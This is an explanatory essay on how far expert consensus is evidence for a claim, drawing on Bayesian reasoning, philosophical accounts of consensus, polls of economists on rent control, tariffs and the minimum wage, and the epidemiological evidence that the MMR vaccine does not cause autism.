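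The same point limits how much any consensus can prove. Let q be the probability that a field would reach a consensus on a claim if the claim were false, and s the probability if it were true. By Bayes' rule, learning of the consensus multiplies the odds that the claim is true by s/q, which is at most 1/q because s cannot exceed 1. Adding experts raises this limit only if it makes a false consensus less likely, which it cannot do if they all rely on the same misleading evidence.

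Suppose a field examines 100 claims, 50 of them true, and q is the chance that it agrees on a false one. If q is 0.3, the field agrees on 15 false claims on average. Even if it also agrees on all 50 true ones, only 50 of its 65 consensus claims are true, or 77%. If q is 0.02, it agrees on one false claim on average, and at best 50 of its 51 consensus claims are true, or 98%.

Both figures are upper limits and assume that true and false claims were equally common to begin with. If the field with q = 0.3 reaches agreement on only 30 of the 50 true claims, the share falls to 67%. If only 10 of the 100 claims were true, the field would agree on those 10 and on 27 false ones, so its consensus would be right about a quarter of the time. A consensus on a surprising claim therefore needs a lower q to be as reliable as a consensus on a likely one.

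For independent experts, q shrinks very fast as their number grows. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports a simulation of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they are independent, all 14 are wrong about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.2 in their underlying tendency to err, this happens about once in 2,000 questions, and with 0.5 about once in 66. Someone who heard only the unanimous verdict could not tell which of these three panels gave it.

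### How q varies

Nobody can look up q for a field, but a layperson can ask what would probably have happened if the claim were false. For the agreement to end, someone would have had to notice the error and say so, and the others would have had to listen.

If vaccines caused autism at any substantial rate, comparisons of vaccinated and unvaccinated children should show it. Teams in several countries have made these comparisons, and a team that found a real effect would have become well known. So q, the chance that experts would agree even if they were wrong, seems low. If a rent freeze made affordable housing much more available, economists would have more trouble detecting it. Cities differ in many ways besides their rent laws, governments don't impose freezes at random, and a simple model that most economists learn early predicts shortages. So q is probably higher for this claim, though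 a layperson can only guess by how much.

Reiss (2019), in *Expertise, Agreement, and the Nature of Social Scientific Facts*, argues that there is no uncontroversial social scientific knowledge. Setting q high for all of economics on this basis would be too crude, because some economic questions are much easier than others. Economists can check fairly directly whether a rent freeze holds down the rents of the tenants it covers, but its effect on the supply of housing ten years later is much harder to establish.

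The strength of expert agreement as evidence also varies within medicine. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of company-funded ones. Companies may have chosen to back the more promising drugs, which would explain some of the gap. Even so, agreement that rests mainly on company-funded studies deserves less weight than the consensus that vaccines do not cause autism.

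### Miller: what best explains the agreement?

Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, treats a consensus as a fact that needs explaining. Experts may agree because they know the answer, but also through luck, because they share a bias, or because they want to present a united front. Miller's example of a united front is a 1956 report from the US National Academy of Sciences on atomic radiation. The geneticists who drafted it disagreed sharply about safe levels of exposure. They hid this because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject and thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty. The report would have looked unanimous whatever the safe level was, so its unanimity was almost no evidence for its conclusions.

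According to Miller, knowledge is the best explanation when three conditions hold together, each to a greater or lesser degree:

- The experts use the same standards of evidence and share the same basic terms.
- The consensus appears to rest on several kinds of evidence that point the same way.
- The people who agree are socially diverse.

The condition on diversity matters even when the evidence looks good. In *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not raise the chances of lung cancer. Population, animal and cell studies all support it, but tobacco companies have paid for every one. Miller reports an objection from the philosopher Jacob Stegenga, who thinks that more rigorous methods of assessing evidence can replace social diversity, and that too much diversity interferes with them. Stegenga may be right about what researchers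 need, but a layperson usually cannot tell how rigorous an assessment was, though she can often find out who paid for it.

The consensus on vaccines and autism does well on all three conditions. The researchers share the standards of epidemiology, they have studied different vaccines and populations, and public bodies in countries with very different health systems have funded them. Economists also share standards, perhaps more tightly than most social scientists do. Their case against the rent freeze draws on theory and on studies of cities that have controlled rents, but these are not wholly separate, because the theory affects how economists interpret the studies. The Clark Center poll does worst on diversity, since the economists it surveys mostly work at leading American universities.

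### Vickers: the 95% threshold

In *What is future-proof science?*, Vickers (2022) proposes that a scientific claim will last if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would call it a scientific fact and those scientists form a large, international and diverse community. The test does not use the direct evidence for the claim. Vickers maintains that no claim meeting this standard has ever been overturned. In *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, Vickers acknowledges that astronomers once believed the sun circled the earth, and that many twentieth-century scientists fiercely opposed continental drift. If Vickers is right that no claim meeting the standard has been overturned, neither opinion can have met it.

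That claim is hard to check. Nobody polled the scientists of earlier centuries, and a community's lack of diversity is easier to see once we know the community was wrong. The threshold alone also gives little protection against shared error, because all of Barnett's strut-watchers would agree about the chicken. The diversity requirement therefore matters a lot, but it is unclear how much diversity is enough.

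The claim that vaccines do not cause autism probably passes Vickers's test, although some scientists would prefer to say that good studies have found no link. The economists' claim about the freeze fails because only 78% of the panel agreed, or 91% without the uncertain votes, and the panel is not international. But the test is for identifying claims that will never need revising. Ruth could have good reason to be 85% sure that the economists are right about rents while accepting that their claim might need revising.

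### Dellsén: why some dissent helps

The philosopher Finnur Dellsén has argued that disagreement among experts on some questions gives laypeople a reason to trust them where they agree. Open disputes are a sign that experts think for themselves and can voice dissent, which makes it less likely that they would all agree on something false.

Suppose Martin thinks vaccine researchers are equally likely to be conformists, who would agree on a false claim half the time, or independent thinkers, who would do so 2% of the time. He then puts the overall chance that they would agree on a false claim, q, at 26%, so their consensus can raise his confidence in a claim from 50% to at most 79%. If he learns that they argue openly about other matters, and that conformists would not, his q drops to 2% and the limit rises to 98%.

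Martin could easily learn this. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities in different countries reached different conclusions about vaccinating healthy young children. They would not have disagreed if researchers automatically approved of every vaccine. Economists argue in public too, most famously about the minimum wage. The three panel members who thought the freeze would help count against the majority view, but they also show that economists at leading universities can take that side under their own names.

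Dellsén's argument is better at ruling out conformity than at ruling out shared methods as the reason experts agree. Economists could disagree about the minimum wage and still share a mistaken assumption about landlords.

### Joshi: social pressure

Hrishikesh Joshi, also a philosopher, argues that when people have social reasons to keep evidence against a view to themselves, the evidence that reaches the public is likely to be one-sided. A layperson who knows about this pressure should lower her confidence in the view, even if all the evidence she has met supports it. Pressure raises q in the limit above because it makes agreement likely whether or not the claim is true.

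Social pressure to agree sometimes arises because the evidence has settled a question. Miller notes that scientists who deny that HIV causes AIDS find it extremely hard to challenge the majority, but still holds that there is a real consensus against them. Their colleagues reject a view that has already failed on the evidence. The geneticists of 1956, by contrast, suppressed a disagreement that was still unresolved. Someone who doubts a consensus because of social pressure should therefore ask whether the pressure began before or after researchers had tested the question.

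A scientist who reported a link between vaccines and autism would certainly meet hostility from colleagues, so Martin's suspicion has some basis. But scientists no longer face pressure from only one side, because the American health secretary now favours the theory. If hostile colleagues had been holding back good evidence, his support gave researchers an excellent opportunity to publish it, yet the secretary still had none to show when CBS News reported on his search.

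An economist who praised a rent freeze might seem to some colleagues to have forgotten basic economics, and that professional pressure could discourage people from publishing favourable results. Political pressure is a less convincing explanation, because American academic economists lean left and rent control is mainly a cause of the left. If anything, their politics should have made them readier to agree with Ruth.

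## What polls of economists show

Ruth's friend relied on one poll of 41 people, but two long-running projects cover far more claims. Researchers have surveyed members of the American Economic Association (AEA), the main professional body for US economists, about once a decade since 1976. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago, which ran the rent freeze poll, has polled small panels of prominent academics on policy statements since 2011, originally as the Initiative on Global Markets (IGM).

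### How the AEA survey measures agreement

Geide-Stevenson and La Parra-Perez published the most recent round in *Consensus among economists 2020* (2024), and their 2021 working paper lists the answers to all 46 statements. In December 2020 the AEA emailed about 8,100 members who had said they were willing to answer research surveys, and about 22% sent usable replies. Removing people outside the United States and likely duplicates left 1,436 responses, compared with 568 in 2011.

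A 22% response rate from the AEA's list is a weakness, though a common one. The 78% who didn't reply could in principle hold any opinion. The respondents had much the same demographic profile as the roughly 10,000 members who answered a different AEA survey in 2018, which is mildly reassuring, but those members had also chosen to take part. *Shifting Perspectives* (Kosnik, Whitehead and Haab, 2025) surveyed environmental economists and had the same response rate, down from 36% a decade earlier.

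Respondents could answer "agree", "agree with proviso" or "disagree". The researchers add the two kinds of agreement together and call the total general agreement. They then apply three tests:

- At least 67% of respondents must be on one side, either in general agreement or in disagreement.
- A chi-square test must show that the answers differ from an even three-way split by more than chance would explain.
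- The relative entropy of the answers, a measure of how spread out they are, must be 0.80 or less.

The researchers calculate relative entropy by multiplying each answer's share by that share's base-2 logarithm, adding the three results, reversing the sign, and dividing by the maximum possible value, about 1.585 for three answers. The result is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if each answer gets a third. A split of 70, 15 and 15 scores 0.75, which passes, and a split of 65, 20 and 15 scores 0.81, which fails. The consensus on a statement is "strong" if the statement passes all three tests, "substantial" if it passes two, and "moderate" if it passes one.

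These labels can mislead. With so many respondents, even a slightly uneven split passes the chi-square test, and 45 of the 46 statements did. "Moderate consensus" can therefore mean hardly any consensus. The two-thirds test is also much easier to pass for agreement than for disagreement. If every economist picked one of the three answers at random, about 67% would end up in general agreement and 33% in disagreement. The labels therefore depend mostly on relative entropy, and its cut-off is a convention. *Alternative consensus measures*, an online appendix to the 2024 article, calls the thresholds "somewhat arbitrary (but consistent)".

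The survey's best-known result is a rise in strong consensus among the 22 statements that have appeared in every round since 1990. Two of them (9%) had strong consensus in 1990, one on tariffs and one on floating exchange rates. By 2020 seven did (32%). The five additions include the claim that tax cuts or public spending stimulate an economy with high unemployment, and two claims about what the government or society ought to do. One of the five, that American incomes should be more equal, scored 0.802 on relative entropy and qualified as strong consensus only because the researchers round to two decimal places.

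Measures that don't depend on a cut-off show a smaller change. According to the appendix, average relative entropy on the 22 statements fell from 0.918 to 0.854, and the share of respondents giving the most popular answer rose from 48% to 55%. Economists agree more than they did in 1990, but on a typical repeated statement only a little over half choose the most popular of the three answers.

### How the Clark Center panels work

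Unlike the AEA survey, which polls many economists anonymously, the Clark Center polls a small panel of named economists. *Views among Economists* (Gordon and Dahl, 2013) describes the original American panel as drawn equally from the top seven economics departments, with a mix of ages and political loyalties. A European panel followed, and the two together have over 80 economists, according to the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel*. Recent American polls have covered Social Security, defence spending and New York's plan for city-owned grocery stores.

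Panel members can strongly agree, agree, say they are uncertain, disagree, strongly disagree or give no opinion. They also rate their confidence from 1 to 10, and the center publishes the results as plain percentages and weighted by confidence. Weighting can help, since people who know a subject well tend to be surer about it, but it also gives more weight to people who are habitually confident. Gordon and Dahl found that panel members with doctorates from Chicago rated their confidence about 1.5 points higher than those with doctorates from Berkeley, after allowing for the kind of question and the person's expertise. By comparison, a large research literature on a question added about 1.2 points.

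Small differences in wording matter too. Since September 2022 the Clark Center has defined a "substantial" effect as one large enough to make a difference to the behaviour involved, and a "measurable" effect as one whose direction is clear, though experts might disagree about whether it is substantial. When the center asked its European panel whether a 10% American tariff would have substantially damaging consequences for many European countries, Franklin Allen of Imperial College London commented that it would probably do damage, but he wasn't sure the damage would be substantial. The rent freeze statement also contained the word "substantially", so some of the 32 economists who disagreed may think a freeze would help a little.

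Panel members answer under their own names, which can affect what they say. Sapienza and Zingales, whose work on the public appears below, suspect that members treat the statements like exam questions and give the answer the literature supports, even where they would advise a government differently. The AEA survey is anonymous, so it should have less of this problem. Agreement in both the panel and the survey is therefore stronger evidence than agreement in either alone.

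### Tariffs and the minimum wage

Since 1990, the AEA survey has used the same wording for two claims: that tariffs and import quotas usually reduce general economic welfare, and that a minimum wage increases unemployment among young and unskilled workers. The table gives the percentage of respondents choosing each answer.

| Round | Tariffs: agree | Tariffs: agree with proviso | Tariffs: disagree | Minimum wage: agree | Minimum wage: agree with proviso | Minimum wage: disagree |
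|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 77.6 | 17.5 | 4.9 | 62.8 | 19.6 | 17.6 |
| 2000 | 73.5 | 20.4 | 6.1 | 45.6 | 27.9 | 26.5 |
| 2011 | 69.7 | 25.3 | 5.0 | 40.0 | 34.5 | 25.5 |
| 2020 | 69.3 | 25.4 | 5.3 | 29.8 | 35.1 | 35.0 |

General agreement among economists on tariffs has stayed at about 95% for thirty years, but unqualified agreement has fallen by eight points, and by 2020 a quarter of respondents added a proviso. Respondents were not asked what their provisos were. Some may have been thinking of national security or new industries, and others of tariffs used as a threat.

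The Clark Center's polls show what happens when the question becomes more specific. Its panel unanimously disagreed that President Trump's steel and aluminium tariffs would improve Americans' welfare, as the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reported. In 2025 the Clark Center (2025) put three narrower statements to its 46 European panel members, ten of whom did not answer. The percentages it published correspond to these votes:

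| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching other countries' trade barriers would substantially reduce the US trade deficit | 2 | 11 | 21 | 2 |
| The threat of retaliation substantially lowers the probability of a trade war | 13 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| If the threat fails, countries would be measurably better off imposing targeted tariffs in return | 14 | 12 | 9 | 1 |

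The panel leaned clearly against the idea that matching tariffs would fix the trade deficit, but it had no consensus on retaliation. Daniel Sturm of the London School of Economics said that in a simple trade model countries should never retaliate, but that in practice they deal with one another repeatedly and need credible punishments. Lubos Pastor of Chicago similarly said that retaliation hurts a country's own consumers but keeps its threats believable. The Clark Center put the same three statements to its American panel.

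Economists also agree less on how much damage tariffs do than on whether they do any. Clark Center's *Tariffs and the Economy* (2025) reports on a conference that October, where participants agreed that American tariffs would harm the American economy but argued about the scale. The effect on prices had been slightly smaller than many economists had estimated that spring. One difficulty was that announced tariff rates stood at about 20% in July, but importers were paying about 11%, because of exemptions and goods already at sea. In Heil, Höslinger and colleagues' *What Do Economists Think About Tariffs?*, the tariff rates that experts recommended also differed widely from one European country to another.

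Martin therefore has excellent support for accepting the economists' general case against tariffs. He would have much less for arguing that Europe should never answer an American tariff with one of its own, because economists' general opposition to tariffs does not show what they think about every policy that involves one.

The share of economists who agree, with or without qualifications, that a minimum wage raises unemployment among young and unskilled workers fell from 82% to 65%. The share who agree without qualifications fell from 63% to 30%. The three possible answers are now so evenly split that relative entropy rounds to 1, its maximum, and random answers would have produced almost the same result.

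The older view follows from the model of supply and demand that students learn first: if a law raises the price of labour, employers buy less of it. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger tested this in a 1994 study. New Jersey had raised its minimum wage in 1992, while neighbouring Pennsylvania had not. Card and Krueger surveyed fast-food restaurants on both sides of the border before and after the increase, and found that employment in New Jersey did not fall relative to Pennsylvania. David Neumark and William Wascher challenged the survey data and found a fall in employment using payroll records, and the two pairs argued over it for years. A 2019 study of 138 state-level increases, by Doruk Cengiz, Arindrajit Dube and colleagues, found that the number of low-wage jobs remained about the same over the following five years.

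Economists also had a theory that could account for such results. If workers cannot easily change jobs, an employer has some power to set wages. To attract one more worker, it may have to raise everyone's pay, so it keeps pay low and leaves some jobs unfilled. A moderate legal minimum can then raise pay without reducing employment, though a high enough one would still destroy jobs. Neumark and others continue to find job losses among the least skilled. The dispute is now largely about how high a minimum can go before it does harm. The survey statement mentions no level, which may be one reason so many respondents choose "agree with proviso".

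This research probably changed economists' minds, but the survey results aren't enough to establish this. Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez offer new research only as a hypothesis for the largest shifts in opinion. The timing fits, since unqualified agreement fell by 17 points between 1990 and 2000, the decade in which Card and Krueger published. But each round of the survey reached different people, so the change could also have come from younger economists replacing those who retired. That would still be a response to evidence if the younger economists had formed their views from the newer studies.

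### Do economists divide into camps?

Gordon and Dahl examined whether economists split into rival schools by politics or university, using the Clark Center panel's answers to 80 statements up to October 2012. Only 6% of answers contradicted the panel's majority, and on 32 statements nobody dissented.

Gordon and Dahl defined consensus generously, because an "uncertain" vote did not count against it. One statement predicted that the Federal Reserve's new policies would raise growth by at least one percentage point in 2012. On this, 41% were uncertain, 54% disagreed and nobody agreed, and Gordon and Dahl treated the result as consensus. About a quarter of all answers were "uncertain" or "no opinion". Under a stricter definition, which counted only the panel's most common answer as the consensus, 30% of answers fell outside it.

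They then tested for camps in several ways. Economists who worked at the same university, or had doctorates from the same one, were no more likely than others to agree with each other. Two people who had worked in Washington for different parties were no more likely to disagree than any other pair. On the statements most likely to divide free-market economists from the rest, the answers were consistent with a single group whose members sometimes vary. Some economists dissented more often than others, but they did not form a bloc.

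Panel members agreed much more often on well-researched subjects. Statements with a large academic literature drew 25 percentage points fewer uncertain answers and 8 points fewer answers against the consensus than statements with none. The panel split almost evenly over whether cheaper natural gas from fracking would boost American exports, a subject few had studied and on which there was no obvious party line.

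Gordon and Dahl's panel agreed more on questions with a larger literature, which is what we would see if agreement came from evidence. This is encouraging for anyone inclined to trust economists, but it is not conclusive, because a growing literature can also spread a shared error. Gordon and Dahl also decided for themselves how large each literature was, and their panel of about 40 people from seven departments was too small to rule out divisions elsewhere in the profession. Bet On It's *An Amazing Consensus among Economists*, a reply to Gordon and Dahl, cites a survey in which 49.3% of economics professors opposed raising the minimum wage and answers on many topics differed by how the professors voted.

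More recent polls show the same broad picture. Sievertsen and Smith examined nearly 400 questions put to the American and European panels and found that about 8% of economists opposed the majority. Nearly a third of answers were "uncertain". Panel members were 14% more likely to give a definite answer on their own speciality than on other subjects. Economists' reputation for never agreeing is therefore largely undeserved, though they often decline to take a position.

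### How far the public differs

The economist Bryan Caplan compared the views of economists and the American public in a series of papers and a book. A 2013 post on the economics blog Offsetting Behaviour, *why we cannot have nice things*, summarises the findings. The public was more pessimistic about the economy than economists were, more suspicious of foreigners and business, and more supportive of policies that create jobs for their own sake. The differences remained after Caplan allowed for income, education and ideology, which suggests that economists don't hold their views simply because they are well-off or conservative.

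In *Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (2013), Sapienza and Zingales asked samples of about 1,000 American households to respond to 19 statements that the Clark Center panel had also considered. On average, the share agreeing with a statement differed by 35 percentage points between the two groups. The gap was still 30 points when they compared the panel only with members of the public who shared its political leanings and trust in markets.

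| Statement, in short | Economists agreeing | Public agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax is a cheaper way to cut emissions than car standards | 93% | 23% |
| "Buy American" rules help manufacturing employment | 11% | 76% |
| The NAFTA trade deal made Americans better off on average | 95% | 46% |
| It is hard to predict stock prices | 100% | 55% |
| School vouchers would benefit most students | 51% | 56% |

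The gap between economists and the public tended to be widest where economists agreed most. If people disagreed only because they hadn't heard what economists think, telling them should have narrowed it. Sapienza and Zingales tried this with three statements, telling people that nearly all economic experts agreed with each. Support for the carbon tax rose from 23% to 26%, and belief in the benefits of NAFTA rose from 46% to 51%, but belief that stock prices are hard to predict fell from 55% to 42%.

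Sapienza and Zingales concluded that economists and the public were answering different questions. An economist comparing a carbon tax with car standards tends to assume that the government will return the revenue to taxpayers. They asked members of the public who preferred car standards whether they would switch if the government promised to cut other taxes, and only 17% said yes. Of the rest, 51% said they didn't trust the government to keep the promise, while 14% said they didn't trust experts. Sapienza and Zingales therefore warned against using the economist panel's answers as a guide to policy. Their warning carries some weight because Zingales sat on the panel and directed the initiative that ran it.

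This gives a layperson a defensible reason to reject what economists seem to recommend. Someone can believe economists about what a carbon tax would do if the government returned the revenue, and doubt that the government would return it. Economists have no special authority on whether a particular government keeps its promises. But this does not explain every disagreement. The claim that stock prices are hard to predict doesn't rest on a hidden assumption about the government, yet only 55% of the public agreed with a unanimous panel of economists, and fewer agreed after hearing the experts' view. Some of the gap must be ordinary error or resistance to being told what to think.

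The public has moved somewhat closer to economists' view of tariffs. *A majority of Americans say Trump's tariff policies will have mostly negative impacts* (TerBush, 2026) reports that 56% expect mostly negative effects and 20% mostly positive ones. People are still less clear about how tariffs work, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Before the Midterms* (2026) reports that Americans are split over who pays them. An earlier article, *What Americans Really Think About Trade and Tariffs*, cites a December 2025 study by the economists Gita Gopinath and Brent Neiman, who found that nearly all of the cost had passed into American import prices.

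### What the percentages leave out

A poll measures how many economists hold a view, but not how good their evidence is. Of the 22 repeated AEA statements, seven had general agreement of at least 80% in 1990. By 2020, five of these had at least 88%, but agreement had fallen from 82% to 65% on the minimum wage statement and from 86% to 61% on the claim that a large federal budget deficit harms the economy. Both had started below the 95% agreement on tariffs, so the size of a majority gives a layperson some indication of how well it will last. But 82% of economists also agreed in 1990 that if the federal budget is to be balanced, it should be balanced over the whole business cycle rather than every year, and that figure rose to 93%. Nobody could have known from the percentages alone which of the two 82% majorities would last.

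Neither lasting nor falling support proves whether the majority was right. To judge that, a reader would need to know whether the agreement rested on a textbook model, a few contested studies or many studies using different methods. The Clark Center's optional comments sometimes help. On the statement about retaliating with tariffs, Christian Leuz of Chicago linked to five pieces of background reading, and Hans-Joachim Voth of Zurich wrote that the standard textbook answer is no but that real life is less certain. Most of their colleagues left no comment, and the published percentages do not show the basis for their votes.

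## How medical consensus is formed, and who speaks for it

No organisation polls doctors as regularly as the Clark Center polls economists. "The medical consensus on vaccines" usually means the published judgements of committees that have reviewed the research. Ruth can therefore find out far more about the basis for the medical view than for the 32 votes against a rent freeze. But she has to know which committee to consult, and in the United States the official and professional bodies now disagree.

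### From studies to a recommendation

In a randomised trial, chance determines who gets a vaccine and who gets a placebo, so the two groups should be alike in everything else that matters. Trials are the best way to find out whether a vaccine prevents a disease, but most are too small to detect a rare harm. If one in 100 children develops autism without the vaccine, a trial would need about 160,000 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.1 in 100 among the vaccinated. Withholding a measles vaccine from that many children would also be unethical.

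Researchers therefore study rare harms mostly by observation. In a cohort study, they follow vaccinated and unvaccinated children and compare what happens to them. In a case-control study, they start with children who have a condition and check whether more of them were vaccinated than similar children without the condition. Parents and doctors decide who gets the vaccine in these studies, so the researchers must adjust for other differences between the families.

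The next step is a systematic review. The reviewers set out in advance how they will search for studies, which kinds they will include and how they will judge quality, which makes it harder to pick only the studies that suit them. If the studies are similar enough, the reviewers pool the results and give the most precise studies the most weight.

Many reviewers then use GRADE, a system that an international group of researchers began developing in 2000. They rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high, and observational studies usually start at low. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies have serious flaws, contradict one another, concern people or outcomes other than those in question, or include too few cases for a precise answer. They also lower it if unwelcome results have probably gone unpublished. They can raise it if the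 effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have pushed the result the other way.

Making a recommendation is a separate step. A committee weighs benefits against harms, considers how certain the evidence is, what patients value and what the treatment costs, and then recommends the treatment strongly or conditionally. A committee can be sure that a vaccine is safe and still not recommend it for everyone, for example because the disease is rare.

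In the United States, this last step has long been the job of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside experts that advises the CDC. Smaller working groups study the research and draft recommendations, and the full committee votes on them. *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), federal judge Brian Murphy's ruling in a lawsuit about the committee, gives an example. When ACIP considered extending the HPV vaccine, which prevents cervical and other cancers, to adults aged 27 to 45, it found that the benefit varied from person to person and that a routine recommendation would be expensive. Instead of recommending that doctors vaccinate unless there is a reason not to, it chose "shared clinical decision-making", in which patients and doctors decide case by case.

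Unlike most economists in the Clark Center's polls, a guideline committee publishes its reasons, so anyone with enough training can check them. But these committees are small. ACIP had 17 members in early 2025, who read the same reviews and discussed them together, so their agreement adds only a little to the evidence in those reviews. Agreement is much stronger evidence when committees in other countries, with their own reviewers, reach the same conclusion.

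### Solomon on consensus conferences

Before systematic reviews were common, American medicine had another way to form a consensus. From 1977 to 2013 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal agency for medical research, held conferences on disputed treatments. Panelists with no financial stake or known position on the question listened to specialists for a day or two, drafted a statement, often overnight, and presented it to the press.

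In *Making Medical Knowledge* (2015), the philosopher Miriam Solomon argued that most of these conferences came too late to settle anything. By the time the NIH called one, the important trials had usually appeared and most researchers had made up their minds. In 1994, for instance, a panel endorsed antibiotics for stomach ulcers caused by bacteria, a decade after the first evidence for the bacterial theory. Solomon thought the conferences mainly spread a view that specialists already held and gave it authority.

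She also doubted that the procedure was a good way to find the truth. Tired people writing against a deadline can be pressured by a forceful chair or by one another. Choosing panel members without a known position made the panel look fair, but it excluded the people who knew most. Once the NIH began commissioning a systematic review before each conference, the panel had even less to contribute.

When specialists were divided, a conference could fail to settle the dispute. In January 1997 a panel declined to recommend routine mammograms for all women in their forties and advised each woman to decide for herself. The US Senate voted 98 to 0 in support of screening, and by the end of March the National Cancer Institute was recommending it.

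Solomon's criticisms weaken the consensus on vaccines and autism less, because it rests on reviews of many studies. But her objection to deadlines and group pressure applies to any committee that votes after a short meeting, including ACIP.

### A poll of scientists

Peter Vickers, who proposed the 95% threshold for lasting scientific claims, has led a project at Durham University that asks scientists directly. In June 2023 his team of 30 philosophers and social scientists sent a single question to 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries, asking whether they agreed that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. A colleague at each institution emailed the question, and scientists could answer in about ten seconds on a five-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement.

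The team received 6,807 answers, a response rate of 34%, compared with 22% for the latest AEA survey of economists. A large majority agreed. The method is cheap and repeatable, so it could show whether a consensus is growing or shrinking, as the AEA survey does for economics.

Unlike the economists' polls, the Durham poll covered scientists of every kind. A geologist who agrees that a virus causes COVID-19 is probably relying on virologists, just as Ruth is, so thousands of such answers are weaker evidence about the virus than a few hundred from specialists would be. They do show that scientists in other fields trust the specialists. The wording also matters, since a cautious scientist might accept the claim but still dislike "beyond reasonable doubt".

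### Does the MMR vaccine cause autism?

In February 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and 12 colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* about 12 children with bowel complaints and developmental disorders. For eight of them, the parents or a doctor linked the first behavioural symptoms to the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). The study had no comparison group. Children usually have their first dose soon after their first birthday, and parents often notice the first signs of autism in the second year, so some children would show signs shortly after the injection even if the vaccine did not cause them. The researchers wrote that they had not proved a link, but Wakefield told reporters that children should have the three vaccines separately.

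Ten of the 13 authors withdrew that interpretation in 2004. The journalist Brian Deer discovered that a lawyer preparing a case against the manufacturers had paid Wakefield, and that the children's records did not match the paper. In 2010, Britain's medical regulator found Wakefield guilty of dishonesty and serious misconduct, and *The Lancet* retracted the paper. The retraction removed the original reason for suspecting the vaccine, but researchers had to compare large groups of children to find out whether the vaccine was harmless.

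The largest comparison comes from Denmark, where national registers record vaccinations and diagnoses, so researchers do not have to rely on parents' memories. Anders Hviid and colleagues (2019) followed 657,461 children born between 1999 and 2010, of whom 6,517 were diagnosed with autism. They adjusted for age, sex, year of birth, other vaccines, autism in siblings and other risk factors. Vaccinated children were diagnosed at 0.93 times the rate of unvaccinated children, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.02. If the study has no other flaws, intervals calculated this way contain the true figure 95% of the time.

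An earlier Danish study, by Kreesten Madsen and colleagues (2002), covered 537,303 children and found a ratio of 0.92, with a wider interval of 0.68 to 1.24. Carlo Di Pietrantonj and colleagues (2020) pooled the two studies in a review for Cochrane, which specialises in systematic reviews. A standard method weights each study by the inverse of its squared standard error, which gives the newer study about 92% of the weight. The pooled ratio is 0.93, with an interval of 0.85 to 1.01, for 1,194,764 children.

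The Cochrane reviewers graded this evidence as moderate, which in the GRADE system means that the true effect is probably close to the estimate. Someone who did not know GRADE might mistake this for serious doubt, but observational studies usually start one level lower.

Hviid worked on both studies, and both used Danish registers, so an error in the registers could affect both. It helps that others have approached the question differently. Luke Taylor and colleagues (2014) pooled cohort studies from several countries and found that children who had MMR had 0.84 times the odds of autism, with a confidence interval of 0.70 to 1.01. In Yokohama, Japan, MMR vaccination fell after 1988 and stopped in 1993. Hideo Honda and colleagues (2005) found that autism diagnoses in one district of the city kept rising, most sharply among children born from 1993 onwards. This kind of study cannot separate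 the vaccine's effect from everything else that changed in those years, but if MMR had caused many cases, diagnoses should have fallen.

A more serious worry is that families who refuse the vaccine may differ from those who accept it. Anjali Jain and colleagues (2015) examined American insurance records for 95,727 children with older siblings. By age two, 84% of children whose older siblings did not have autism had received MMR, against 73% of children with an autistic older sibling. The second group was also more likely to be autistic for other reasons. This difference would make the vaccine look safer than it is, so researchers adjust for autism in older siblings or analyse these families separately. Among the 1,929 children with an autistic older sibling, those who had one dose by age two were diagnosed with autism at 0.76 times the rate of those who had none, with a confidence interval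 of 0.49 to 1.18.

### What the studies cannot exclude

The upper end of Hviid's confidence interval is 1.02, so the result is compatible with an increase of up to about 2%. About 1% of the children in the study received a diagnosis, so a 2% increase would mean two extra cases for every 10,000 vaccinated children. The interval for American children with an autistic older sibling is much wider and includes increases of up to 18%.

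A larger effect could also exist in a very small group. Suppose one child in 1,000 had an unknown vulnerability and the vaccine raised that child's risk of autism from 1% to 10%. This would add about one case per 10,000 children and raise the overall rate by 0.9%, an increase too small for the Danish study to detect.

In its altered web page on autism, the CDC used this kind of gap to argue that the evidence does not support the claim that vaccines do not cause autism. The agency was right that studies have not ruled out every possible effect, but no study of any product could, so the relevant question is how large an effect remains possible. In the United States, autism diagnoses rose from about one in 150 eight-year-olds in 2000 to one in 31 in 2022. An increase of 2% could not explain a nearly fivefold rise, and most American children were already getting the MMR vaccine in 2000.

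The CDC's complaint is stronger for vaccines given in the first year of life, which have been studied less than MMR. Some of these, unlike MMR, contain aluminium salts, which strengthen the immune response. Niklas Andersson, Hviid and colleagues (2025) studied 1,224,176 Danish children born between 1997 and 2018, who had received different amounts of aluminium by age two, partly because Denmark's vaccines had changed. For each extra milligram, the rate of developmental disorders, including autism and attention deficit disorder, was 7% lower, with a confidence interval of 3% to 10% lower.

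| Study | Children | Comparison | Ratio of diagnosis rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madsen and colleagues, 2002 | 537,303 | MMR or none | 0.92 (0.68 to 1.24) |
| Jain and colleagues, 2015 | 1,929 with an autistic older sibling | One dose of MMR by age two or none | 0.76 (0.49 to 1.18) |
| Hviid and colleagues, 2019 | 657,461 | MMR or none | 0.93 (0.85 to 1.02) |
| Andersson and colleagues, 2025 | 1,224,176 | Each extra milligram of aluminium | 0.93 (0.90 to 0.97), all developmental disorders |

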